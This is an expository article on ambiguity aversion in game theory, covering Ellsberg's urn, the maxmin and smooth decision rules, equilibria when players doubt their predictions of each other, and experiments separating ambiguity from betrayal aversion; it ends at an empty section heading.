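# Ambiguity About What Others Will Do, and the Demand for Familiar Partners, Monitoring and Simple Contracts

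## What it means to face ambiguity about another player

In game theory, a player faces strategic ambiguity when it does not know what another player will do and cannot put a probability on it. A bank that lends to shopkeepers may know from its records that one in twenty fails to repay. Economists call this risk, because the bank knows the probability of default but not whether a particular shopkeeper will repay. When a borrower comes from a trade the bank has never financed, the bank may know only that the chance of default is between 2 and 30 percent. Economists call this ambiguity, meaning uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown. Someone who prefers a bet with known probabilities to a comparable bet with unknown ones is ambiguity-averse.

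Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) point out in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* that the founders of game theory let players attach a probability to every uncertainty, and that no workable theory of ambiguity existed at the time. The theories of ambiguity that economists now use grew out of a puzzle about an urn.

### Ellsberg's urn

The puzzle comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know, so there may be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. Someone will draw one ball, and the player chooses among bets that pay $100 or nothing.

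| Bet on | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Both times they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know. No set of probabilities for the three colors can explain both choices. The first choice implies that red seems likelier than black. The second implies that "black or yellow" seems likelier than "red or yellow" and, since yellow is in both bets, that black seems likelier than red. Changing how much the person values money doesn't remove the contradiction, because all four bets have the same two prizes.

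The choices violate the sure-thing principle, a rule central to the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Under this principle, if two options pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect the choice between them. Both bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, yet the preference reverses when that amount changes.

*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews decades of experiments that confirm the pattern, some of them with actuaries and insurance underwriters, but there are many exceptions. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportion. A standard model of ambiguity aversion better fit the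 choices of 42.9 percent of the subjects, while a model with a single fixed probability better fit those of 44.8 percent. On average, subjects were only mildly averse to ambiguity.

### Two decision rules

The maxmin rule is the blunter of the two standard ways to describe such choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who gave it its axioms in 1989, supposed that a person with too little information to settle on one probability distribution keeps a whole set of them in view and judges each option by the least favorable:

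$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\;\sum_{s}p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Here $f$ is the option, $s$ is a state of the world (the color of the ball), and $f(s)$ is what the option pays in that state. The function $u$ turns payoffs into utility, $p$ is one distribution over the states, and $C$ is the set of all distributions the player thinks possible. The sum is the expected utility of $f$ under $p$, and the minimum is the lowest value of that sum across the distributions in $C$.

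For the urn, let $C$ contain every distribution that gives red probability 1/3, and let winning have utility 1 and losing 0. Red is worth 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. Black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3, because all 60 unknown balls may be black, and "black or yellow" is worth 2/3. These values reproduce the usual choices. The worst case depends on the bet. The player values black as if the urn held no black balls, and "red or yellow" as if it held 60. A narrower set gives the same choices, as long as the probability of black ranges from below 1/3 to above it.

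Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a gentler rule, in which every distribution counts and the bad ones count for more:

$$V(f)=\sum_{p\in C}\mu(p)\;\varphi\!\left(\sum_{s}p(s)\,u(f(s))\right)$$

Here $\mu(p)$ is the weight the player gives to the possibility that $p$ is the right distribution, and $\varphi$ is an increasing function applied to the expected utility under each $p$. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility with the average probability, and ambiguity makes no difference. If $\varphi$ is concave, a fall in expected utility lowers $\varphi$ by more than an equal rise increases it, so the player is ambiguity-averse.

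Machina and Siniscalchi work this through for a player who thinks only two urns are possible, one with 60 black balls and one with 60 yellow, gives each a weight of one half, and uses the square root for $\varphi$. Red scores 0.577 and black 0.408; "black or yellow" scores 0.816 and "red or yellow" 0.789. The player makes the usual choices, but the preference is less stark than under the maxmin rule, because the bet on black is worth as much as a known one-in-six chance of winning rather than nothing.

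Economists like the smooth rule because it separates the player's uncertainty, given by the distributions and their weights, from the player's aversion to that uncertainty, given by $\varphi$. The maxmin rule is the limit of the smooth rule as this aversion grows without bound.

### A known partner and an unknown one

Both rules carry over to a game if the other player's actions replace the colors. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) write the smooth rule for a player who is unsure how strategies are distributed among the people they may meet. Each possible distribution gives each of the player's own strategies an expected payoff.

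Suppose a player can trust a partner or take the outside option of dealing with nobody. Trusting gives a payoff of 10 if the partner cooperates and 0 if it does not, while the outside option gives 4. Utility equals payoff. The player knows that partner A cooperates with probability 0.5, but knows only that partner B's probability of cooperating is between 0.3 and 0.8.

Trusting A has an expected payoff of 5. Trusting B has an expected payoff of anything from 3 to 8. A maxmin player values B at 3, so it deals with A, and if A is unavailable it takes the 4 and leaves B alone. A player who simply took the midpoint of B's range, 0.55, would value B at 5.5 and prefer it to A. The smooth rule fills in the ground between them. Suppose the player gives half its weight to 0.3 and half to 0.8, and convert the resulting values back into payoffs:

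| How the player treats B's range | Value of B | Choice when A and B are both available | Choice when only B is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 5.5 | B | B |
| Smooth, $\varphi(x)=\sqrt{x}$ | 5.20 | B | B |
| Smooth, $\varphi(x)=-1/x$ | 4.36 | A | B |
| Smooth, $\varphi(x)=-1/x^2$ | 3.97 | A | outside option |
| Maxmin | 3 | A | outside option |

A player avoids B only if they are fairly averse to ambiguity. A third rule, which Machina and Siniscalchi also describe, puts a weight $\alpha$ on the worst expected payoff and the rest on the best, so B is worth $3\alpha+8(1-\alpha)$. That is less than A once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.6, and less than the outside option once it exceeds 0.8. Dembo and colleagues estimate weights that cluster just above 0.5, the point of no aversion. Those estimates come from choices between assets and may not carry over to partners, but if they do, the typical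 subject would still choose B here. The maxmin player is the limiting case $\alpha=1$, which is useful because its behavior is easy to work out.

### What else could make a player refuse B

Risk aversion differs from ambiguity aversion and enters the formulas through $u$. It applies to A as much as to B. If the player's utility function is $\sqrt{x}$, trusting A has an expected utility of 1.58, compared with 2 for a sure payoff of 4, so the player turns A down too. If it judges B by the midpoint, it still ranks B above A. Risk aversion can therefore explain why someone deals with nobody, but not why someone deals with A and avoids B while thinking B more likely to cooperate.

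A pessimistic belief is harder to distinguish from ambiguity aversion. A player who is convinced that B cooperates with probability 0.3 also values B at 3 and makes exactly the same choices as the maxmin player. The two differ only when they can also bet that B won't cooperate. Li and colleagues use matching probabilities to detect this difference. An event's matching probability is the known chance of winning a prize that a person finds exactly as good as winning the same prize if the event happens. The pessimist's matching probabilities are 0.3 for "B cooperates" and 0.7 for "B does not", which add up to 1. The maxmin player's are 0.3 and 0.2, because the worst case for a bet against B is that B cooperates with probability 0.8. A sum below 1 indicates ambiguity aversion. Risk aversion doesn't affect the measure, because both bets in each comparison have the same prizes.

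Betrayal aversion, which means disliking a loss more when a person caused it than when chance did, could also keep a player from choosing B, even without ambiguity.

In politics and business, "strategic ambiguity" usually means leaving one's intentions unclear on purpose, as a government does when it will not say whether it would defend an ally. Some economists also use the phrase for contracts whose terms the parties leave vague. "Deliberate vagueness" is a better name for these uses because they describe something a player does, whereas game theorists use "strategic ambiguity" for a situation a player is in. B might be vague to keep the player guessing, but B's range may be just as wide when B is merely new and has hidden nothing.

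### How a mind differs from an urn

The example treats B's range as a fixed, known fact about B. That works for an urn, because its contents don't depend on who bets on them. But a partner may act on what it expects the player to do, and it may gain from the player's loss. Whether B cooperates can depend on whether B expects the player to trust it, which depends on what the player expects of B, so part of the ambiguity comes from the game itself.

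A partner also knows things about itself that the player does not. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, observe that people seldom offer gambles for no reason, and that the offer alone "tends to be bad news". For example, someone selling a used car has usually driven it and knows more about its condition than the buyer does. A player betting on a ball drawn from an urn has no reason to draw this inference unless they suspect the experimenter.

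However, a player can imagine being in a partner's place, which would not help in predicting a draw from an urn. Li and colleagues argue that people treat the acts of other humans differently from acts of nature, even outside a game, because human acts come from a deliberating mind. They call this social ambiguity. It makes the experiments harder to interpret, since a player may be cautious because the partner is a person or because the partner has a stake in the outcome.

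Evidence about a partner also depends on the player's own choices. A player who always takes the outside option never sees what B would have done. In the theory that Battigalli and colleagues build on this point, a player who has played many rounds knows the odds of each outcome for the actions they have been taking, but may still know nothing about the odds for other actions.

### Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake

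The Ellsberg choices are an error by Savage's standard, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein defend that verdict. They consider choices rational if people would stand by them after being shown what they imply. They think ambiguity aversion fails this test once people make decisions in sequence.

Suppose a maxmin player faces the same urn, with a prize of 10. Before the draw, the player may pay 3 to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. Someone then draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is not, the player bets on red or black, again for 10. A player who did not pay should plan to bet on red, which guarantees an expected payoff of 10/3, while black guarantees nothing. A player who did pay should plan to bet on black, because black and yellow together have a known chance of two thirds, which guarantees an expected payoff of 20/3 minus the 3, or 11/3. So the player pays, and on hearing "not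 yellow" it bets on black. Had it not paid, it would have bet on red after the same news and with the same two bets available. Money already spent has changed the decision, which introductory economics courses warn against.

Suppose instead that the player reconsiders after the announcement. The chance of red now lies between one third and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and two thirds, so a player using the maxmin rule chooses red and abandons the plan that made the payment worthwhile. A player who foresees this would even pay to avoid hearing the announcement.

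Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people who avoid ambiguity in experiments are misapplying a habit of caution. Caution makes sense outside the laboratory, where the other side can often shift the odds or knows them better. In support, they cite an experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy, in which 96 percent of subjects who could correctly combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 percent of those who could not were averse to it.

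Ellsberg had seen such choices differently. He called them deliberate and orderly, and wrote of reasonable people who do not wish to obey Savage's axioms. Later defenders tried to say what makes these choices reasonable. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards. A choice is objectively rational if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution the player thinks possible, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is the higher one. Choosing A over the outside option is objectively rational, because A is worth 5 and the outside option 4. Neither A nor B is objectively rational over the other, since B may be worth 3 or 8. The player still has to choose, and comparing the lowest expected utilities is one defensible way to do so.

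Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, answers Al-Najjar and Weinstein more directly. He grants that treating ambiguity aversion as a taste, like a taste for sweets, does not show it to be rational. But he argues that the trouble with sequences of decisions proves less than they think, because if ambiguity is real, planning under it may be hard. In his view, a person who lacks the evidence for a single probability should not pretend to have it and should look for a choice that is robust across the reasonable probabilities. He regards ambiguity aversion as a "semi-rational" relative of this search for robust choices.

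The two camps disagree less than they seem to about dealings with other players. Al-Najjar and Weinstein hold that caution makes sense when another player is better informed and may act against one's interest, and B nearly always knows more about B's intentions than the player does. They would have the player work out from B's incentives how bad the outcome is likely to be, whereas an ambiguity theorist specifies a range of probabilities and an attitude toward ambiguity. This difference in method has practical consequences. Both camps can justify refusing to deal with B when B has something to gain from defecting, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein would call the refusal a mistake if B is only unfamiliar and as uninformed as the player.

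### Three predictions

If players do choose in something like the maxmin way, three kinds of behavior should follow, whether or not it is rational.

Players who face ambiguity about others should stay with familiar partners. Experience lets a player replace a range of probabilities for what a partner will do with a single estimate, so the player keeps the familiar partner even when an unfamiliar one would do better on average.

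They should also pay more for monitoring (learning what a partner does, has done or is like) or for restriction (removing some of the partner's possible actions). A maxmin player values B by B's lowest probability of cooperating, so a restriction that raised it from 0.3 to 0.45 would raise B's value from 3 to 4.5. A player whose alternative was the outside option would pay up to 0.5 for that restriction. The prediction is less certain for monitoring, because the same preferences can make a player pay to avoid information.

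The prediction about simpler contracts concerns a principal, who offers a contract, and a hired agent, who works under it. A principal who doesn't know what the hired agent can do has no basis for designing an elaborate bonus scheme. The principal may do better with a simple contract that has a good guarantee, meaning that the principal's minimum payoff is high across everything the principal thinks possible. The main candidate is a linear contract, which pays the hired agent a fixed share of output.

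All three also have more ordinary explanations. Firms keep old suppliers because switching costs money, watch their staff because some staff steal, and sign short contracts because lawyers are expensive. To distinguish between the explanations, we need cases like B, where the unknown partner has the better midpoint and switching costs nothing.

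## Equilibrium when players doubt their predictions of each other

When each player's choice depends on what it expects of the others, game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own. Each player responds optimally to a correct belief about the others, which leaves no room for ambiguity about them. Players may randomize, but the others know the odds. A goalkeeper facing a penalty taker who kicks left 60 percent of the time knows that percentage, so the goalkeeper faces risk rather than ambiguity. Bade (2007), in *Ambiguous Act Equilibria*, finds this assumption reasonable for professional soccer players, who have a great deal of experience to draw on, but not for someone who meets an opponent for the first time.

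### Doubt inside an equilibrium

In 1994 the economists James Dow and Sérgio Werlang modeled players who predict each other correctly but lack confidence in their predictions. They replaced probabilities with weights that need not add up to 1. A player might give a weight of 0.6 to "the other cooperates" and 0 to "the other defects". The missing 0.4 is the player's doubt, and an ambiguity-averse player acts as if all of it fell on the worse outcome. Two players' beliefs form an equilibrium if each expects the other to take only actions that are best responses given the other's own belief, as *Granny versus Game Theorist* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2006) restates the definition.

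Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey have developed this approach since then, and have extended it to players who respond to ambiguity with optimism. The simplest preferences they use are neo-additive. In the notation of Eichberger and Kelsey (2013), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, slightly adapted, a player values its own action $a$ at

$$V(a)=(1-\delta)\sum_{b}\pi(b)\,u(a,b)+\delta\Big[\alpha\min_{b}u(a,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{b}u(a,b)\Big]$$

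Here $b$ is the other player's action, $u(a,b)$ is the resulting payoff, and the distribution $\pi$ is the player's best guess about $b$. The weight on ambiguity, $\delta$, is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the player doubts that guess, while $\alpha$ measures the player's pessimism. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its expected payoff, its worst payoff and its best payoff.

The formula is a special case of the rule that puts weight $\alpha$ on the worst expected payoff. The player considers every distribution that gives each action at least $1-\delta$ times its probability in the best guess. If the player expects cooperation and $\delta$ is 0.4, the chance of cooperation may be anything from 0.6 to 1. A player with $\alpha=1$ uses only 0.6, as the maxmin rule requires.

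The equilibrium analysis takes $\delta$ and $\alpha$ as given characteristics of each player. Each player has a best guess about what the other will do, and the formula uses that guess to determine which of their own actions they value most. The guesses form an equilibrium if each one gives positive probability only to actions that the other player values most. When $\delta=0$ for both players, this is the ordinary Nash condition. When $\delta$ is above 0, a player may predict the other's action correctly and still choose as though the prediction might be wrong.

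### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses stag gets 10 if the other also hunts stag and 0 if not, while a hunter who chooses hare gets 6 either way. Without ambiguity, the hunters can settle on both hunting stag or on both hunting hare.

A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag values stag at $10(1-\delta)+10\,\delta(1-\alpha) = 10(1-\alpha\delta)$. If the hunter is fully pessimistic ($\alpha=1$), this value is $10(1-\delta)$, which falls below 6 once $\delta$ passes 0.4. The hunter then hunts hare while still expecting the other to hunt stag. A hunter who expects the other to hunt hare values stag at $10\,\delta(1-\alpha)$, so enough optimism can still make stag attractive.

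| Doubt $\delta$ | Pessimism $\alpha$ | Value of stag, expecting stag | Value of stag, expecting hare | What both hunters can settle on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 10 | 0 | stag or hare |
| 0.3 | 1 | 7 | 0 | stag or hare |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | hare only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | stag or hare |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 7.2 | stag only |

If one hunter doubts the other enough to give up on the stag, the other will foresee this and give up too. But unless the first hunter is very pessimistic, this takes a lot of doubt. If the pessimism weights just above 0.5 that Dembo and colleagues estimated for choices between assets applied here, $\delta$ would have to reach nearly 0.8 before the hunter gave up.

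Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2008), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, find the same pattern in a model of peace-making. Two sides each choose how much effort to make, and the conflict ends only if both make full effort. When effort is worthwhile only if the other side makes it too, enough ambiguity leaves a single equilibrium, which is no effort if the two sides are pessimistic and peace if they are optimistic.

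In these two games, ambiguity selects among outcomes that were already Nash equilibria, but it can also produce behavior that no Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. It gains 4 if it enters and the monopolist accommodates, loses 6 if the monopolist starts a price war, and gets 0 if it stays out. A price war would hurt the monopolist too, so a monopolist who thinks entry even slightly possible prefers to accommodate. A fully pessimistic entrant expects this and values entry at $4(1-\delta)-6\delta$, which is negative when $\delta$ is above 0.4. It then stays out even though it correctly predicts that the monopolist would not fight. In a Nash equilibrium, an entrant that expects accommodation enters, however large the losses from a price war.

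Eichberger and colleagues suspect that the entrant would become more confident as evidence about the monopolist built up. But an entrant that stays out gathers no such evidence. This problem is central to the theory of self-confirming equilibrium.

### When caution means more cooperation

The safe action is uncooperative in the stag hunt, but in other games it can be the cooperative one. Suppose two neighbors depend on the same levee, and repairs by either one are enough to hold back the river. Protection is worth 10 to each, and repairing costs 4. A neighbor who repairs the levee gets 6 for certain, while one who doesn't gets 10 if the other repairs it and 0 otherwise.

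The payoffs are the same as in the stag hunt, but the sure 6 now comes from contributing. A fully pessimistic neighbor who expects the other to repair will also repair once $\delta$ passes 0.4. If both neighbors are like this, both repair. Without ambiguity, either one would leave the job to the other, or both would repair with probability 0.6, which makes each indifferent. Doubt also raises the probability needed for indifference. At $\delta=0.2$, a fully pessimistic neighbor is indifferent only if their best guess is that the other repairs with probability 0.75.

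The two games differ in how one player's action affects the other's incentives. Actions are strategic complements if a player gains more from doing more when the other does more, as when a second hunter joins the first. They are strategic substitutes if the player gains less, as when a neighbor finds the levee already repaired. In both games, a player is at least as well off when the other does more, so a pessimist gives extra weight to the possibility that the other will do little. This makes the pessimist's own effort look less worthwhile when actions are complements and more necessary when they are substitutes.

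Eichberger and Kelsey prove the result for complements in general. If every player benefits when the others do more, greater pessimism in any one player lowers the actions in both the highest and the lowest equilibrium or leaves them unchanged. For substitutes, an earlier version of the paper, *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2006), proves the opposite, but only for games in which all players are alike and behave alike. When players differ, one may do more out of caution and the others may respond by doing less, so the overall effect is unclear.

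Both results reverse if the other player's action does harm, because a pessimist then fears that the other will do too much. An ambiguity-averse player's response to more ambiguity therefore depends on two features of the game:

| | More by the other helps the player | More by the other hurts the player |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | does less (stag hunt, price competition) | does more (arms race) |
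| Substitutes | does more (levee) | does less (quantity competition) |

The market examples come from Eichberger and colleagues. Firms that compete by choosing quantities fear that a rival will flood the market, so pessimistic firms produce less and prices rise. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 0.1. Without ambiguity, two firms would each produce 0.30, at a price of 0.40. If they are fully pessimistic and $\delta$ is 0.5, each produces about 0.27 and the price is about 0.47. A regulator might mistake this for collusion. Firms that compete by setting prices fear that a rival will undercut them, so pessimism leads them to charge less and makes them look less cooperative.

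An early experiment gave the approach some support. In *Granny versus Game Theorist*, Eichberger and colleagues had 54 people play twelve games against a game theorist, a grandmother from an East German village, or one another. They expected students to find the grandmother harder to predict than the professor, and the students played more cautiously against her than against him, but no differently than against fellow students. In four of the games, which resembled a stag hunt, the risky joint action paid 100 and the safe one paid from 25 to 97. Across all the games, subjects played safe more often where the theory made caution more attractive. But a player who put the chance of cooperation at 80 percent would also switch to the safe action as its payoff rose, so this pattern alone does not show ambiguity aversion. Kelsey and le Roux later tested the predictions for complements and substitutes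 directly.

### What an observer could detect

Bade lets players choose ambiguous strategies. In her example, a professor must decide whether to examine her students on topic A or topic B. She could pick one, roll a die, or choose topic A if the basil plant in her garden grew more than 300 leaves by the end of term. Students who know that she uses the plant know her strategy exactly but still can't put a probability on topic A. Bade can therefore use Nash equilibrium unchanged, because players can have correct beliefs about each other's strategies and still face ambiguity. Bade also requires that players don't coordinate by basing their choices on the same ambiguous event, and that they agree on which events are possible.

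Under these conditions, two players who are averse to ambiguity can choose the same combinations of actions in equilibrium as two players who are indifferent to it can choose in a Nash equilibrium. An observer therefore could not detect ambiguity aversion just by seeing which combination the players chose. The result does not cover how often each combination occurs.

The proof starts from the actions that one player, Ann, uses in equilibrium. If another option, including randomizing, did at least as well against everything the other player, Bob, might do and better against some of it, Ann would switch to it. So no such option exists, which implies that some single probability distribution over Bob's actions makes every action Ann uses a best response. The same argument gives a distribution over Ann's actions that makes every action Bob uses a best response. If each player randomizes according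 to the distribution over their own actions, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

With three players the argument fails, because two of them may need different distributions to justify their responses to the third. In Bade's example, players 1 and 2 can each keep or break an agreement, while player 3 chooses left or right. If both keep the agreement, all three get 3, and if both break it, all three get 1. If only one breaks it, the payoffs are as follows:

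| Who breaks the agreement | That player's payoff if 3 chooses left | That player's payoff if 3 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | 0 | 8 |
| Player 2 alone | 8 | 0 |

Suppose everyone knows the probability that player 3 chooses right. Player 1 keeps the agreement only if that probability is at most 3/8, and player 2 only if it is at least 5/8. No probability satisfies both conditions. Now suppose player 3 relies on something like the basil plant, so that the others know only that the probability lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Under the maxmin rule, player 1 values breaking the agreement as if the probability were 1/4, and player 2 as if it were 3/4. Each values breaking the agreement at 2, so both keep it.

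### How far beliefs may stray from actual play

Bade's result for two players seems to contradict the levee and the entry game, where ambiguity changed what players did. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what players can fear. In the levee equilibrium, each neighbor will certainly repair but fears that the other won't.

Theorists have proposed several limits on such fears. Klibanoff's (1996) is the loosest and requires only that the other player's actual strategy be among those the player thinks possible. Marinacci's (2000) adds that every distribution the player considers must give some probability to each action the other actually uses. Dow and Werlang's rule lies between these two. Lo's (1996) is the strictest and lets a player fear an action only if it would be a best response for the other. Lo's rule rules out the levee equilibrium. A neighbor who strictly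 prefers to repair would never leave the levee alone, so the other neighbor cannot fear that under the rule, and without that fear has no reason to repair.

Bade argues that under the looser rules, disagreement between players explains much of what theorists attribute to ambiguity aversion. She proves that any two-player equilibrium under Klibanoff's rule can also arise between ordinary players who each hold a single probability but disagree about what can happen. For example, two neighbors would also both repair if each put the other's chance of repairing at one half. She also raises the practical objection that an observer who sees a neighbor leave the levee alone cannot tell whether this refutes the equilibrium, because that neighbor was certain to repair but the other thought she might not. Bade prefers Marinacci's approach to the other loose rules because it fixes the amount of ambiguity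 in advance.

Eichberger and Kelsey reply that a rule as strict as Lo's effectively brings back Nash equilibrium, and so cannot describe departures from it. In their view, a player may reasonably doubt that the other is rational or has understood the game correctly. They also object to two of Bade's assumptions. The first is that an event which matters to a player when it brings a bad outcome must also matter when it brings a good one. Bade had already shown that she could drop this assumption if she excluded equilibria in which someone uses an action that is never better and sometimes worse than another. The second, more important assumption is that players agree about how ambiguous each strategy is, so the neighbor finds her own behavior as hard to predict as the other neighbor does. Eichberger and Kelsey instead assume that people are unsure about others' behavior but not their own.

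Eichberger and Kelsey's assumption seems better for dealings with an unfamiliar partner, since the partner usually knows what it intends and the player doesn't. Bade's fits players who have watched each other for a long time. But if nobody measures $\delta$ separately, Eichberger and Kelsey's assumption lets a theorist explain almost any cautious choice by supposing enough doubt.

### Unpredictable on purpose

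Player 3 in Bade's example gains from being hard to predict, since the agreement holds and player 3 gets 3. Riedel and Sass (2011), in *The strategic use of ambiguity*, study such deliberate vagueness in what they call Ellsberg games. Each player may use an urn like Ellsberg's, as well as dice and coins, to choose an action. The others follow the maxmin rule. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium, but there are also new ones, some quite different.

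A peace negotiation shows how a third party can use such an urn. In the version in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji, 2019), a large country wants two small ones to make peace. If they do, the one that the large country then favors gets 5 and the other gets 4. If the talks fail, the large country can punish one of them, which then gets 0 while the other gets 10, or it can stay neutral, and each gets 6.

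No threat with known odds brings peace, because the two small countries together get 9 from peace and at least 10 from a breakdown, so at least one of them must expect to gain if the talks fail. The large country therefore uses a secret device to choose between two plans. Under the first, it punishes country 1 if the talks fail and favors country 2 if they succeed. Under the second, it does the reverse. Country 1 fears the first plan, under which peace is worth 4 to it and a breakdown 0, while country 2 fears the second. If both follow the maxmin rule, it is enough for peace that, as far as they know, the probability of the first plan could be as low as 4/9 or as high as 5/9.

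Hanany and colleagues use the smooth rule instead and find that peace is an equilibrium if the small countries are sufficiently averse to ambiguity. Each then acts as if it were the one more likely to be punished. Two countries without ambiguity aversion would also make peace if they held such opposite beliefs. More generally, Hanany and colleagues prove that ambiguity aversion does not change the set of possible equilibria if players' beliefs may differ in any way. If the players must share the same beliefs, whatever those are, ambiguity aversion can add equilibria but never removes any. Peace under such a threat is therefore evidence of ambiguity aversion only if there is reason to think that both countries had the same information.

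### Threats and news in games played over time

If the talks succeed, the large country never has to carry out its threat, so the small countries may doubt that it would. To rule out empty threats, Hanany and colleagues require each player's strategy to be the best available at every point where the player might act. Suppose the large country gets 1 from punishing whoever broke off the talks, 0 from punishing the wrong country, and $x$ from staying neutral. It sees that the talks have failed but not who ended them. If $x$ is above 1, it would always stay neutral. The small countries know this, so peace fails however much they dislike ambiguity.

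If $x$ is between 0.5 and 1, the threat works only if the large country would blame country 1 under one plan and country 2 under the other. But the device gives no information about who broke off the talks. Hanany and colleagues add a condition that rules out blame that depends on the plan in this way. The large country must then be willing to punish either country on the same evidence, which is possible only if it thinks them equally likely to be guilty. Punishment is then worth 0.5, so peace requires $x$ to be at most 0.5.

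In games played over time, news can lead a player to abandon a plan that it had good reason to make, as happened to the maxmin player after the urn announcement. Hanany and colleagues avoid this by requiring that a strategy be best both at the start and after any news. They prove that players in such an equilibrium behave as if they revised their beliefs by a modified version of Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. The modified rule accounts for how well the player's plan would do under each distribution the player considers possible, and it keeps the original plan optimal.

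Under Hanany and colleagues' approach, players never pay to avoid free information. The drawback is that what a player believes after hearing news depends partly on its payoffs and plans. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi has objected to such rules because he thinks ambiguity should depend only on information. Other theorists keep Bayes's rule and let players foresee that they will change their minds, and these players sometimes refuse free information. The choice of approach matters for monitoring, because only under the second might an ambiguity-averse player turn down a free report on what its partner has done.

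## Whether people's caution toward others comes from ambiguity

Someone who won't lend to a stranger may dislike not knowing the odds of repayment, may expect the stranger to default, or may dread being cheated more than losing the same money to bad luck. Only the first reason is ambiguity aversion, but any of the three can lead to the same refusal. To tell them apart, experimenters either vary one while holding the other two fixed, or measure each separately.

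### Choosing which stranger to play

Pulford and Colman (2007) had 195 people choose between a game in which the odds of the co-player's moves were known and an equivalent game in which they were unknown, then play the game they chose. In the first game, the co-player was indifferent between their moves, so a participant could treat the moves as equally likely. In the second, the co-player belonged to one of several types, each with a different move that was best for it whatever the participant did. Participants generally preferred the game with known odds. Fear of betrayal is an unlikely reason, because they depended on an unidentified co-player in both games.

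Half the participants knew that the types were equally likely, which makes the odds the same in both games. Among people who expected to wait a week for the results, those who knew the odds were significantly less averse to the ambiguous game. Participants who knew the odds faced no unknown probabilities, so any who still avoided that game were avoiding a two-stage lottery. Halevy's subjects disliked ambiguity mostly when they could not combine such stages correctly, which suggests that some of the effect comes from difficulty with the arithmetic.

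### A person or a lottery

The main evidence for betrayal aversion comes from the trust game. The truster can choose a sure 10 points for each player or let the partner decide the outcome. A trustworthy partner gives each player 15, and a selfish one takes 22 and leaves the truster 8.

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, ran this game with students in six countries, 833 people across all versions. Each truster stated the smallest share of trustworthy partners at which they would trust. If the actual share was at least that large, the truster trusted. Otherwise both players got 10. For a second group, a lottery with the same payoffs replaced the partner's decision. Another person still received the 15 or 22, so feelings about that person's payoff could not explain a difference between the groups.

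Let 15 points have utility 1, 8 points utility 0 and the sure 10 points utility $s$. A truster then accepts the lottery if its chance of success is at least $s$. If betrayal has an extra cost $b$, the share $m$ that the truster demands from partners satisfies

$$m-(1-m)\,b=s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{s+b}{1+b}$$

A truster who cared only about average earnings would demand 29 percent from both the lottery and partners. People demanded about 40 percent from the lottery and 55 percent from partners. Those averages imply that $b$ is about 0.33, meaning that a betrayal lowered utility by an extra third of the difference in utility between the best and worst payoffs. The gap between what people demanded from partners and from the lottery was 25 percentage points in Oman and 22 in the United States, but only 8 in Brazil and 9 in China, where it was not statistically significant.

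Bohnet and colleagues argued that neither beliefs nor ambiguity could affect these answers. A truster who would accept any chance above 40 percent should say 40 percent, whatever they think the actual share will be. The argument holds for a player who follows the maxmin or smooth rule and believes the announced share. Stating their true cutoff, $s$, gives the highest expected utility for every distribution of possible shares, so it is also best under either rule.

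Li and colleagues, in their study of social ambiguity, object that people may not consider each possible share separately. Trusters name a cutoff before they learn the share, and may judge the plan as a whole, with its unknown chances of ending up with 15, 10 or 8. Suppose, using Eichberger and Kelsey's formula, that a fully pessimistic truster has $s=0.4$ and thinks all shares equally likely. A cutoff of 40 percent has an expected utility of 0.58, but it could leave the truster with 8, so they value it at $0.58(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is their doubt about their prediction. A cutoff of 100 percent guarantees a utility of at least 0.4. If $\delta$ exceeds 0.31, the truster demands certainty, even though they would accept a known 50 percent chance. If people doubt their predictions about partners more than those about lotteries, they will demand more from partners even without fearing betrayal.

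### Measuring beliefs and attitudes separately

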